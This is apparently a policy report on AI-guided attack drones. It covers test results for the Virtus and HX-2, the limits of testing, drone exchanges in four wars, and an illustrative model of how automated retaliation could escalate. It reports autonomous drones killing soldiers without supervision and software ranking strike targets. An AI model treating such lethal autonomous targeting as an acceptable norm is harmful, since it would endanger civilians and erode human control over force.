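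Other official figures don't show how often the drones fail, because they count successful strikes but not attempts. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold during 2026. DroneXL (2026) reports the ministry's count of 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, nearly a third of them against people. In a separate trial with eight manufacturers, at ranges of up to 25 km and under jamming, the ministry found that "certain solutions" had completed the full cycle, which is too vague to give a success rate.

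Reports of deaths have the same weakness. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that quadcopters near Bakhmut killed Russian soldiers in a "Terminator mode". Even if the claim is true, judging the software's accuracy would also require knowing who else it flagged.

### Two German drones

The German armed forces have bought two loitering munitions, Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2, after trials with very different results. In autumn 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Virtus had missed its target in all four strike attempts in front of British and German forces (see also DroneXL, 2026). Two of the misses were in Kenya. In Germany, a drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into a wood, according to The Jerusalem Post. Stark said the exercises were experimental and that more than a dozen missions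 in Kenya had succeeded, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports only two launches there, both misses. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless Stark was including flights that were not strike attempts.

By December, Germany's most senior soldier, General Carsten Breuer, was putting the hit probability of both drones above 90%. DroneXL (2025) reports that he based this on evaluations at a German training centre, where footage showed the drones homing in on a truck-sized target. The engineers may have fixed a great deal in two months, or the test may have been easier. A tester would need 29 hits without a miss to be 95% confident that the hit rate is above 90%.

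Germany's procurement office announced in *Loitering Munition* (2026) that two attack drones had passed live-fire tests in November 2026. The tests focused on the final approach and the warhead. An operator decides whether to attack. The office did not disclose the number of launches or the success rate, according to UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (2026).

The HX-2 is a rare case with figures from both trials and a front line. Helsing claims close to 100% hits in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. In Ukraine the drone reached its target in 5 of 14 missions, or 36%, according to internal German defence ministry data that Politico described and Világgazdaság's *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026) summarises. Helsing objects that this is too little data for reliable statistics. The objection is partly fair, because 14 missions are compatible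 with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%, but they are not compatible with a rate near 100%. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of this few hits in 14 missions would be about one in a million.

It is much less clear whether the targeting software was to blame. Világgazdaság attributes most of the failures to technical problems rather than Russian electronic warfare, while Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames jamming. Geekweek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?*, based on reporting in the newspaper Die Welt, lists unstable video, limited automatic target detection and clumsy touch controls. It also cites a Bloomberg report that only a quarter of the drones launched successfully. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* draws on the same Bloomberg reporting and adds that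 some units lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, navigation and target acquisition. If those units flew any of the 14 missions, the 36% figure partly reflects drones without the software.

Helsing disputes much of this. It calls the document behind the Bloomberg report unverified. In a statement quoted by Kyiv Post, it denies a high failure rate at take-off and says it expects its test results to "translate well" to the battlefield. A spokesperson told DW in January 2026 that first results from tests at the front were "encouraging". The weapon probably did perform worse at the front than in trials, but this difference reflects the whole system, including the catapult and video link, and it is not known how much of it was due to the software.

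### What peacetime tests leave out

All these tests used one weapon against a target that did not fight back with a system of its own. In an automated exchange, two systems would react to each other, and neither owner can rehearse that in peacetime.

The most obvious obstacle to testing how opposing systems would interact is that neither side has the other's software. Ukrainian firms encrypt theirs so that Russia can't copy it from captured drones, and no armed force would share its rules for responding to an attack with an enemy. Testers have to use a stand-in that their colleagues write from intelligence and guesswork, so they learn only how their system behaves against their idea of the enemy.

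Even if testers had both systems, there would be too many combinations to check. Suppose each system can behave in 30 distinct ways. Testers can check each system separately in 30 runs, but there are 900 pairs of behaviors and 27,000 sequences of three moves. An update to either system may also make the results obsolete. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models to keep up with new decoys and camouflage, so a test result might apply to a pair of versions that are both in use for only a few weeks.

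Even systems on the same side interfere with each other. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces when CSIS published its paper in March 2025, complained that Ukrainian jamming frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones. Those units share a command and can telephone each other, but two enemies would have neither advantage.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If 500 test flights produce no wrong strike, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% would still mean about 3 wrong strikes in a launch of 500 drones. The rule also assumes that the test flights are independent of each other and resemble wartime conditions. If all the drones share a flaw that appears only in conditions absent from the test range, 500 flights are little more likely to reveal it than one.

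### How well people do the same job

None of this proves that people would do better. The remote pilots in CSIS's interviews contend with fatigue, stress, bad weather and poor pictures. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres. A person supervising a machine may also fail to catch its mistake, as in 2003, when Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft that their system had wrongly classified as missiles. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot recalls a strike 20 km away that he could not have made without AI guidance. Reuters describes the target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank", which suggests some doubt about what it was, even though a human chose it.

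Software has clear advantages at narrow tasks. It can keep a drone pointed at a moving vehicle without radio delay and scan empty fields without fatigue. CSIS found that one or two drones with autonomous navigation can often do the work of eight or nine without it. This could spare civilians, because drones that miss their targets often crash with a live warhead.

These are good arguments for letting software steer, and perhaps for letting it point out objects that an operator might overlook. They are much weaker arguments for letting it decide what to attack, because a high hit rate makes strikes on the wrong targets more effective as well as strikes on the right ones.

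A fair comparison would show the same recorded scenes to pilots, to software, and to pilots who approve or reject what the software proposes, all with the same picture quality and time to decide. The scenes would contain civilians, people who are surrendering, and military objects in realistic proportions, and an independent team could add decoys. The scorers would count missed targets and wrongly chosen objects separately, each as a share of all the objects shown. They would also check whether errors occur on the same scenes, because copies of one program will probably fail together. Different pilots may make different mistakes, although bad intelligence can mislead them all.

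By a standard calculation, such a study would need about 4,700 civilian objects in each group to tell a wrong-selection rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Any defence ministry could afford this using recorded video, but no ministry or manufacturer appears to have published such a study. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it without oversight. They want detailed public reports on capabilities, deployments and outcomes.

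The risk to civilians could depend as much on what the software replaces as on its error rate. When jamming has cut the link to the pilot, a drone can only select its own target or abandon the attack. Abandoning the attack puts no civilian at risk from the drone's choice of target, but it may leave the army's own soldiers under fire. Software could therefore have a lower error rate than the average pilot in the study and still be more dangerous for civilians, if armies mainly used it for attacks they would otherwise have called off.

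## Wars in which both sides have used these weapons

In four wars since 2020, both sides have had attack drones of some kind: Armenia and Azerbaijan, Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and the United States and Israel against Iran. The drones differed a good deal from war to war, as did the share of targeting done by software. For the risk of an automated exchange, it matters even more who decided to strike back, how soon they did so, and what kept the exchange from growing.

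### Armenia and Azerbaijan, 2020

Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over Nagorno-Karabakh from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Azerbaijan used the Harop and other Israeli loitering munitions alongside the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a reusable drone that drops small guided bombs. The war is a weak example of use by both sides. Armenia had exhibited its own loitering munition before the war, but it used its drones mainly for reconnaissance, and there is little public evidence that they destroyed much.

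Operators normally pick the Harop's targets. Azerbaijan's drones supported a ground offensive whose timing its commanders decided, and the two sides did not take turns launching drone strikes. The fighting stopped when Russia brokered a ceasefire after Azerbaijan captured the town of Shusha.

Other armed forces studied the war closely. India's army drew on it and on the war in Ukraine when designing the defences that later faced Pakistani drones, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

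### Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine involves far more of these drones than the other wars. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone firms The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, told Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, that Ukraine would make over 7 million FPV drones this year. That is about 19,000 a day, though it is a manufacturer's forecast. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, attributes 70–80% of all casualties on both sides to drones. He argues that constant aerial observation forces both armies to move in small groups, which makes a breakthrough at the front almost impossible. Both sides therefore try to decide the war elsewhere, Ukraine by striking logistics and energy targets deep inside Russia and Russia by attacking Ukrainian cities.

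Only a small share of these drones has any AI guidance. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS could confirm AI guidance in just 10,000 of them, or about half of one percent, though she cautioned that the real total might be much higher (Breaking Defense, 2025). By some estimates, Ukraine was using up that many drones in an average month. Most of these confirmed drones had software only for the final approach, so an even smaller share could select a target.

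Dozens of Ukrainian units now fly The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with terminal guidance, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). But in March, the KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still found AI in Ukrainian systems to be "mainly human-in-the-loop." Six months later, Amy McAuliffe wrote in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that nobody has reliable figures for drones with autonomous functions, but that reports suggest they are a small percentage of the millions flown.

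A small percentage can still be a lot of drones. Half of one percent of 7 million is 35,000.

One expert in UNN's survey sees AI selecting and recognising targets "practically every time" Ukrainian units show footage of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. This is compatible with the low overall share, because long-range strikes are a small part of the war and the units choose which footage to publish. It is also hard to tell from a video whether the software found the truck or an operator had already marked it. Still, an average over all drones probably understates how much autonomy is used in long-range attacks on moving supplies, the task for which autonomy is best suited.

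The most detailed claim that Ukrainian drones have killed people without supervision comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer who spoke to New Scientist. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells his account, in which ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no video link or other connection. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the drone. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

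UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, calls these statements the only evidence to date of soldiers dying in such an attack. One engineer's recollection is weak evidence, and its conflict with reports that people had preprogrammed the drones remains unresolved. Even on his account, people decided to attack, picked the area and launched the drones, and the software would have selected only the victims.

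### Interceptors, rules and replies in the Ukraine war

Ukraine also uses interceptor drones, which ram an incoming Shahed or reconnaissance drone or explode beside it. According to a photo caption in UNITED24 Media, interceptors account for nearly 30% of aerial kills and reach success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. The 95% figure is a best case, and the caption doesn't include who measured it or over how many attempts.

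In this war, fast automated action is easiest to justify for interceptors, because the target is approaching and normally has nobody on board. Interceptors are also unlikely to start an exchange of strikes, because nothing lands on the other side's territory. The danger would come from connecting the same radars and microphones to weapons that automatically fire back at the launch site, but no public source describes either army doing this.

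The two governments have different stated policies on human involvement. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, so presumably the ministry has an internal rule but the state has no wider framework. The rule seems inconsistent with former minister Fedorov's statement that a Ukrainian drone chose its own targets in Crimea without a radio link. Either the ministry allows exceptions or it interprets "verify" loosely.

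Russian officials also speak of human control, but McAuliffe finds that they mean something weaker by it. They stress that people can modify a system, deactivate it or restrict the kinds of target it may attack, but they do not insist that a person verify each target before a strike. A drone like the V2U, which has no apparent link to an operator, could satisfy the Russian position as long as somebody had set its limits before takeoff, but it would violate the Ukrainian rule.

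It is easiest to see who decides on replies when the attacks are largest. Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing Operation Spiderweb, which hit Russian airbases on 1 June 2025. After a telephone call with Vladimir Putin on 4 June, Donald Trump said Putin had told him he would have to respond. Russia launched a large drone and missile attack on the night of 5 June, about five days after the Ukrainian operation, and its defence ministry presented the attack as a response.

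At the front, it is much harder to say which strikes are replies. The Ukrainian ministry's count of video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025 averages more than 2,200 a day. A crew that sees a vehicle attacks it, whether or not the enemy has just attacked someone nearby. Pilots and their commanders make these decisions, and hardly any of them leave a public record.

Jamming, air defences and production capacity limit the drone strikes between Russia and Ukraine, but political agreements to limit them have been brief. In March 2025 both governments accepted a 30-day halt to strikes on energy sites, and each soon accused the other of breaking it.

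### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, is the best-documented exchange in which each side sent drones in response to the other's. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack, which Pakistan denied, calling it a false flag operation (McClafferty, 2026, *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*). The fighting that followed was the worst between the two countries since 1999 according to *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025), and since 1971 according to McClafferty.

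The sequence below mostly follows the Stimson Center's chronology, which the center presents as a first draft because both countries produced so much misinformation. All times are in Indian time.

| When | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, shortly after midnight | Strikes nine sites that it links to terrorist groups, using cruise missiles, artillery and drones, and avoids military targets | Claims to shoot down six Indian jets. There is evidence for up to four |
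| Night of 7–8 May | Fires at incoming drones and names 15 places under attack | Apparently sends drones in waves, but denies it |
| 8 May, morning | Sends Harpy and Harop drones against air-defence radars and claims to have "neutralized" one in Lahore | Claims to intercept 25 Harops, but acknowledges four injured soldiers and some damage |
| Night of 8–9 May | Sends armed drones against four air-defence sites and claims to have destroyed a radar | Apparently sends another wave of drones, perhaps a larger one |
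| Night of 9–10 May | Strikes at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near the capital at about 3:00 | Fires short-range ballistic missiles and larger kamikaze drones at Indian bases |
| 10 May, 15:30 | Agrees to a ceasefire by hotline | Agrees to a ceasefire by hotline |

Pakistan's military gave the count of 25 Harops and said it stopped all of them, a statement that Dawn's *Drone warfare escalates Pakistan-India conflict* repeats. Indian officials said that Pakistan had made several hundred drone attacks by 9 May. The Stimson Center found unequivocal evidence that Indian guns and missiles fired at something on those first two nights, but it found no pictures of drone wreckage from the mornings after.

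Drones probably caused few of the deaths. The conflict appears to have killed fewer than 200 people. More than 50 of them died along the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, where the two armies fired small arms, mortars and artillery.

### What the drones did in May 2025

India flew at least six models. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) lists the Harop, Harpy, Nagastra-1, Warmate R, Warmate 3 and ASL drones, and describes three waves between 7 and 10 May.

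The Harpy is the most relevant of these weapons to the question of autonomy because it was designed to find and attack radars by itself. If Indian crews used it that way, an autonomous weapon took part in fighting between two nuclear-armed states, but no public source confirms which mode they used. Even if the Harpy picked its own targets, Indian commanders had ordered the attack and chosen the areas.

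Pakistan's drones seem to have been simpler. Indian officials named the Turkish Songar, a small armed drone, and the Indian press described most of the others as basic aircraft that cluttered radar screens and made air-defence crews reveal themselves. On the last night Pakistan added the Yiha-III, a larger Turkish kamikaze drone. The Express Tribune's *Military notes of Indo-Pak conflict* reports "swarm drones" and loitering munitions aimed at 26 locations. "Swarm" may mean only that there were many drones. No published evidence suggests that Pakistani drones selected their own targets.

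India's air defences seem to have stopped most of the incoming Pakistani weapons. Indian officials acknowledged limited damage at four places, and satellite pictures show almost none. Pakistan's Yiha-III drone carries a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of an Indian cruise missile's, so it could have hit targets without causing damage visible in those pictures. India's missiles visibly damaged several Pakistani airbases.

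### Who decided, and how fast

India launched its opening strikes 15 days after the Pahalgam attack. The exchange then sped up. Pakistan's first drones apparently came less than 24 hours after those strikes, and India counterattacked the next morning.

There is good evidence that people decided on these replies. Indian commanders have described an "escalation control mechanism" through which the three services coordinated their attacks. Air Marshal Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said India struck on 10 May because the leadership had concluded, after repeated Pakistani drone attacks, that it "was time to convey some message". Pakistan's military spokesman said on 9 May that India would get its answer "in our own timing". Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government had not hit back sooner, which suggests that the response was not triggered by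 a preset rule.

The shortest gap between one side's attack and the other's came on the last night, and it is also the hardest to interpret. India reported high-speed missiles arriving at its air bases after 1:40, and Indian missiles hit Nur Khan at about 3:00, some 80 minutes later. But the Indian operation combined decoys, anti-radar drones and several kinds of missile against targets across Pakistan, so planners must have prepared it well before 1:40. The final order may have come before or after Pakistan's first missile.

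Pakistani accounts instead put India's attacks first. Dawn's *TIMELINE* (2026) begins the day's escalation with Indian attacks on Pakistani bases, and The Express Tribune describes Pakistan's use of missiles and drones as retaliation. The Stimson Center concludes that neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was".

The same confusion had already arisen on 8 May, when each government could honestly count its own strikes as replies and the other's as escalation. India described its morning attack as a reply in the same domain and with the same intensity. Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones the night before, so its public saw an unprovoked attack. Even Pakistanis who believed India's version could object that Indian drones had reached Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities, in return for attacks on much smaller Indian cities.

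### The route to the ceasefire

Several things kept the exchange limited. India did not strike military targets on the first day, though this probably left Pakistani air defences intact and may have led to the loss of Indian aircraft. There is no evidence that either side sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, and ground forces fought only in and around Kashmir.

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries, and found that both sides believed they could control escalation. She argues that this belief led them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. Most of her interviewees' accounts are presumably hindsight from people who did not have to give the orders.

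Outsiders were less confident. On 8 May the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". By the evening of 9 May, after what CNN described as alarming intelligence, he had telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn him of a high probability of dramatic escalation. Nobody has published what the intelligence was. The call came before the heaviest night of strikes, so those strikes can't have prompted it.

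The next morning went roughly as follows:

- **8:00.** Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons.
- **About 8:30.** The US State Department published a summary of a call between Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. Munir seems to have agreed to pursue a ceasefire in that call, or the foreign minister did shortly afterwards.
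- **9:15.** Pakistan's director-general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart on the hotline between the two headquarters. He did not get through. India's explanation is that the general was in meetings.
- **11:00.** Pakistan's defence minister said that no meeting of the National Command Authority was scheduled.
- **About 11:30.** The State Department announced that Rubio had also spoken to India's foreign minister, who reportedly told him that any proposal had to come through the military hotline.
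- **13:15 and 15:30.** The two generals spoke briefly, then again, and agreed to stop.

The two sides reached the agreement six and a quarter hours after the first attempt to use the hotline. An Indian journalist close to the government reported that someone on the Pakistani side also called during that time about a feared attack on the port of Karachi. The delay may have been dangerous, but both armies held their fire long enough for officials to work out what to say.

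The ceasefire took effect at 17:00, according to NDTV's *Timeline Of India-Pak 100-Hour Missile, Drone War Over Pahalgam Terror Attack* (2025). Trump announced it at 17:25 as an American achievement. India insists that the two armies settled it themselves. Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo* (2025) notes that the Indian and Pakistani governments gave different accounts. The Stimson Center credits the United States with a major role, mainly as a go-between.

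Oneindia's *Here's How India, Pakistan Worked Out Ceasefire Deal* reports that Pakistani drones reappeared over Kashmir and Gujarat within hours of the ceasefire. India called this a violation and said its forces were giving an "adequate and appropriate response". But the ceasefire survived, and officials could treat a few late drones as less than a new attack.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Both sides used essentially the same type of drone in the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. The United States had copied its one-way attack drone, LUCAS, from Iran's Shahed-136. *The First AI War*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, puts the price of a LUCAS at $35,000, against at least $2.4 million for a Tomahawk missile. Iran sent drones and missiles against Israel and against American forces and other targets in the Gulf. Its drones reportedly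 killed six US military personnel in Kuwait and struck three of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

MP-IDSA describes LUCAS as having AI for autonomous and swarm manoeuvres, but cites no specific source for that claim. Drones can also fly in a coordinated group without choosing targets. The institute has more evidence for AI at an earlier stage, in software that helped American staff sort intelligence and rank possible targets. This included Palantir's Maven system, which drew on Anthropic's language model Claude.

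The United States carried out almost 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. That rate is not a measure of how long anyone considered each target, and planners could have chosen many of the targets in the preceding weeks. These were also opening strikes rather than replies to an attack.

Iran responded quickly. By 1 March, its missiles and drones were attacking Kuwait, and the strain of the mass drone attack on Kuwaiti forces contributed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shooting down three American F-15E jets by mistake.

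It is much less clear who in Iran ordered what. The first strikes targeted senior leaders and command centres, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Units that lose contact with headquarters may follow orders written beforehand. People would still launch the weapons, but they would be applying a rule for retaliation rather than weighing the latest strike. MP-IDSA's account, which relies on press reports up to mid-March 2026, does not examine this. It contains no sign that Iranian or American software launched counterstrikes by itself, and it covers only the first weeks, so it can't explain what eventually limited the exchange.

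### Programmes that would widen two-sided use

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

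A new combatant command needs legislation, and the planners want to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December. They write that if Congress doesn't act in time, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore begin work in some form without a new law.

The name suggests more than the mission, which the memorandum describes as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange". Remotely piloted drones would fit that description. The published parts of the memorandum don't cover who would select targets or authorise replies. Mass production still matters here because a shortage of pilots makes autonomy more tempting.

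After its first drones with an autonomous final approach succeeded, Ukraine's government planned to expand production drastically, according to Breaking Defense. Ukrainian defence technology firms raised about $129 million in 2025, and the KSE Institute found that the largest investments went into AI and software. Investors regard these as less risky than making weapons and less constrained by export rules. If they are right about exports, targeting modules could reach other armed forces sooner than complete drones do. Ukraine's army is among those buying the technology, although President Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

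In East Asia, opposing sides own such weapons but have not used them on each other:

- **China and Taiwan.** China bought the Harpy in the 1990s and has since built anti-radar drones of its own, and Taiwan makes a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang. In June 2024 the United States also approved the sale to Taiwan of up to 291 Altius and 720 Switchblade loitering munitions.
- **North and South Korea.** South Korea has owned the Harpy for more than two decades. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The reports came with photographs of exploding targets, which can't show whether the software had found them.

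These facts about inventories and displays don't show how any of the four governments would authorise a reply, and there is no public sign that any of them has connected its sensors to an automatic counterstrike. The Harpy and its imitators still deserve some attention, since radars are among the first things either side would want to destroy in a war over Taiwan.

### How firmly the record puts people in charge of replies

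Both sides have used attack drones against each other in at least three of the four wars. It is doubtful whether Armenia used them in the fourth. According to public evidence, people decided whether to strike back in all four wars, though this evidence is much stronger for some wars than for others.

| War | Evidence that people decided on replies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia and Azerbaijan | Azerbaijan ran a planned offensive, and its Harops normally had operators | Orders from either side, and good evidence of Armenian drone strikes |
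| Russia and Ukraine | Leaders prepared and announced major attacks days or months ahead | Records of how front-line units respond, and how often software chose the target |
| India and Pakistan | Officials explained the timing and purpose of strikes and ended them by telephone | The orders themselves, the Harpy's mode, and an honest Pakistani account of the first two nights |
| United States, Israel and Iran | No reports of automatic counterstrikes | Who ordered Iran's replies after its leaders died |

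The evidence that people decided when to retaliate is strongest for India and Pakistan, because much of it shows officials arguing, hesitating and choosing when to act. For Iran, the finding rests mostly on the lack of reports of automatic counterstrikes, and a government with a system for launching them would have little reason to publicise it.

Automatic return fire would be most likely to go unnoticed in Ukraine. A battery or drone unit that used it along a few kilometres of front would add a handful of strikes to the thousands each day, and outside observers would find it very hard to distinguish from a unit whose crew returned fire quickly.

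## How one strike could trigger the next without a human decision

The reply ratio is the average number of reply strikes that one strike sets off automatically. A unit that returned fire automatically would add little to a war if most of its strikes went unanswered, but much more if the reply ratio were above one. The model below and its numbers are this report's own illustration, not an estimate for any real army.

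### The reply ratio

The ratio is the product of three quantities, which follow the links of the exchange from sensor to launch:

reply ratio = chance that the side under attack detects the strike and attributes it to the enemy × chance that a standing rule allows an automatic reply × munitions per reply

Every munition fired in reply counts as a new strike, even if air defences shoot it down, because the other side may detect it and respond. The exchange grows if each strike triggers more than one new strike on average, and dies out if each triggers fewer than one, as an epidemic does with infections.

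Suppose a side detects and attributes 80% of strikes, its rules allow an automatic reply to half of those, and each reply consists of two drones, each counted as one strike. The reply ratio is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. If both sides work this way, one strike leads on average to 0.8 more strikes, those lead to another 0.64, and so on. The average total, including the original strike, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

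With three drones per reply, the ratio is 1.2, and the average total number of strikes no longer has a limit. It reaches about 32 after ten rounds of replies and about 225 after twenty.

| Munitions per reply | Reply ratio | Average number of strikes after ten rounds | If nothing intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | Stops at about 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | Stops at 5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 32 | Keeps growing |
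| 4 | 1.6 | 290 | Keeps growing |

The sensors, the rules and the two governments' intentions are the same in every row. A staff officer might raise the standard reply from two drones to three because too many were failing to reach their targets, and this would turn an exchange that dies out into one that grows.

These are averages, and chance matters a lot in the early rounds. With a ratio of 1.2, the first strike has a 60% chance of drawing no reply, and later strikes may go unanswered too, so the exchange stops by itself about 82% of the time. In the other 18%, it grows until people or shortages stop it. Even at this ratio, two armies would have about a one in twenty chance of going through fifteen border clashes without a runaway exchange.

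That calculation treats each strike's chance of triggering a reply as independent, which is probably too optimistic because a standing rule stays in force from one strike to the next. If the 0.5 means that the rule is in force on half of all days, then with two drones per reply the ratio is 1.6 on those days and zero on the others. The average is still below one, at 0.8, but a strike on a day when the rule is in force leads to about 290 strikes in ten rounds. As with a common-cause failure in targeting software, the average is a poor guide to the worst day.

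The ratio can also change during an exchange. Once a war has visibly started, both sides will tend to blame the enemy for every explosion, and their rules may call for larger replies at a higher state of alert. Both changes raise the ratio, while strikes that destroy radars or launchers lower it.

### What one side's restraint can do

If a person on each side must approve every reply and refuses half of them, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and one strike leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 strikes, counting the first. In this arithmetic the person doesn't need good judgment, since refusing half the replies at random would have the same effect. But approving nearly everything would not be enough, because with a starting ratio of 1.2, people have to refuse more than one reply in six to bring it below 1.

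In 2019, Iran destroyed an American RQ-4 Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge, an Australian defence publication. The United States instead launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radar and missile units.

But people do not always refuse. The Forge also describes an exchange in February 2018 that began when an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israel shot it down and attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. Israeli leaders chose to retaliate, so the case shows that an exchange of strikes can escalate with people making the decisions, but not what automation would do.

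When the two sides have different ratios, the exchange grows if the product of the ratios is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose that side A answers each strike with 0.4 strikes on average and side B answers with 2.0. The product is 0.8, so the exchange shrinks by a fifth on average each time both sides have responded, and it eventually ends even though B launches more strikes than it receives. As long as B's ratio stays at 2.0, A can make the exchange die out by keeping its own ratio below 0.5, which doesn't require B's agreement or knowledge.

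Restraint on one side doesn't necessarily keep the exchange small. The total averages 7 strikes if B strikes first but 15 if A does, because B's heavy reply comes before A's restraint has any effect. A may also have to accept more damage than it inflicts, which its public and generals may not tolerate for long.

Slight restraint by one side may not be enough to prevent escalation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) recounts how an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon in April 2011, after two sellers' pricing programs had reacted to each other for weeks. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. Ordinary rules could produce such a rise. If seller A always charges 1% less than seller B, and B always charges 25% more than A, the price rises by about 24% per cycle (0.99 × 1.25 ≈ 1.24), even though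 A undercuts B every time.

The textbook's price took weeks to climb that high, so a runaway can be slow. It requires that the product be above 1 and that nobody is checking.

### False alarms and empty launchers

A ratio below 1 ends each exchange but does not prevent a false alarm from starting another. Suppose sensors mistake a flock of birds for an enemy drone. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, the rules have a 0.5 chance of sending two drones in reply. This makes one real strike on average, which leads to an average total of five. One such alarm a week would produce about 260 strikes a year between two governments that had never decided to attack each other.

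An army that makes its sensors more sensitive detects more real attacks but also gets more false alarms. This increases both the reply ratio and the number of exchanges that start. An exchange could also start if a drone misjudges its position and hits something across the border, or if a third party that wants the two sides to fight launches a strike.

Finite stocks limit how long an exchange can last. If each side has assigned 100 drones to automatic replies and the ratio is 1.2, one side runs out in the nineteenth round on average, after about 185 strikes. With 10,000 drones on each side, this happens at about the 45th round. A hundred times as many drones allow only a little more than twice as many rounds, because most of the strikes occur near the end.

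An empty launcher also stops only the automatic part of the exchange. Crews can reload it, and by then their commanders would be looking at the damage from well over a hundred strikes.

### Ten rounds at the speed of a drone

Software can decide to strike within a split second, but a drone still has to fly to its target. Writers on autonomous weapons often stress the speed of the software. Altmann and Sauer, for instance, describe software that would have to react to signs of an attack within a split second. At an assumed 185 km/h, slightly slower than the Israeli Harop, a drone needs about 13 minutes to fly 40 km and 2 hours 10 minutes to fly 400 km.

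If each side waits for a strike to land and then takes 2 minutes to detect it and launch a reply, one round over a distance of 40 km lasts 15 minutes. The table compares ten such rounds with ten in which a person takes another 30 minutes to make each decision.

| Distance | Flight time | Ten rounds, automatic | Ten rounds, with a 30-minute human decision in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 13 minutes | 2.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
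| 400 km | 2 hours 10 minutes | 22 hours | 27 hours |

If a person takes half an hour to decide whether to strike back, an exchange at 40 km takes three times as long as it would without that delay. At 400 km, the same delay adds less than a quarter to the total time, so an army gains little speed by removing the person from long-range replies.

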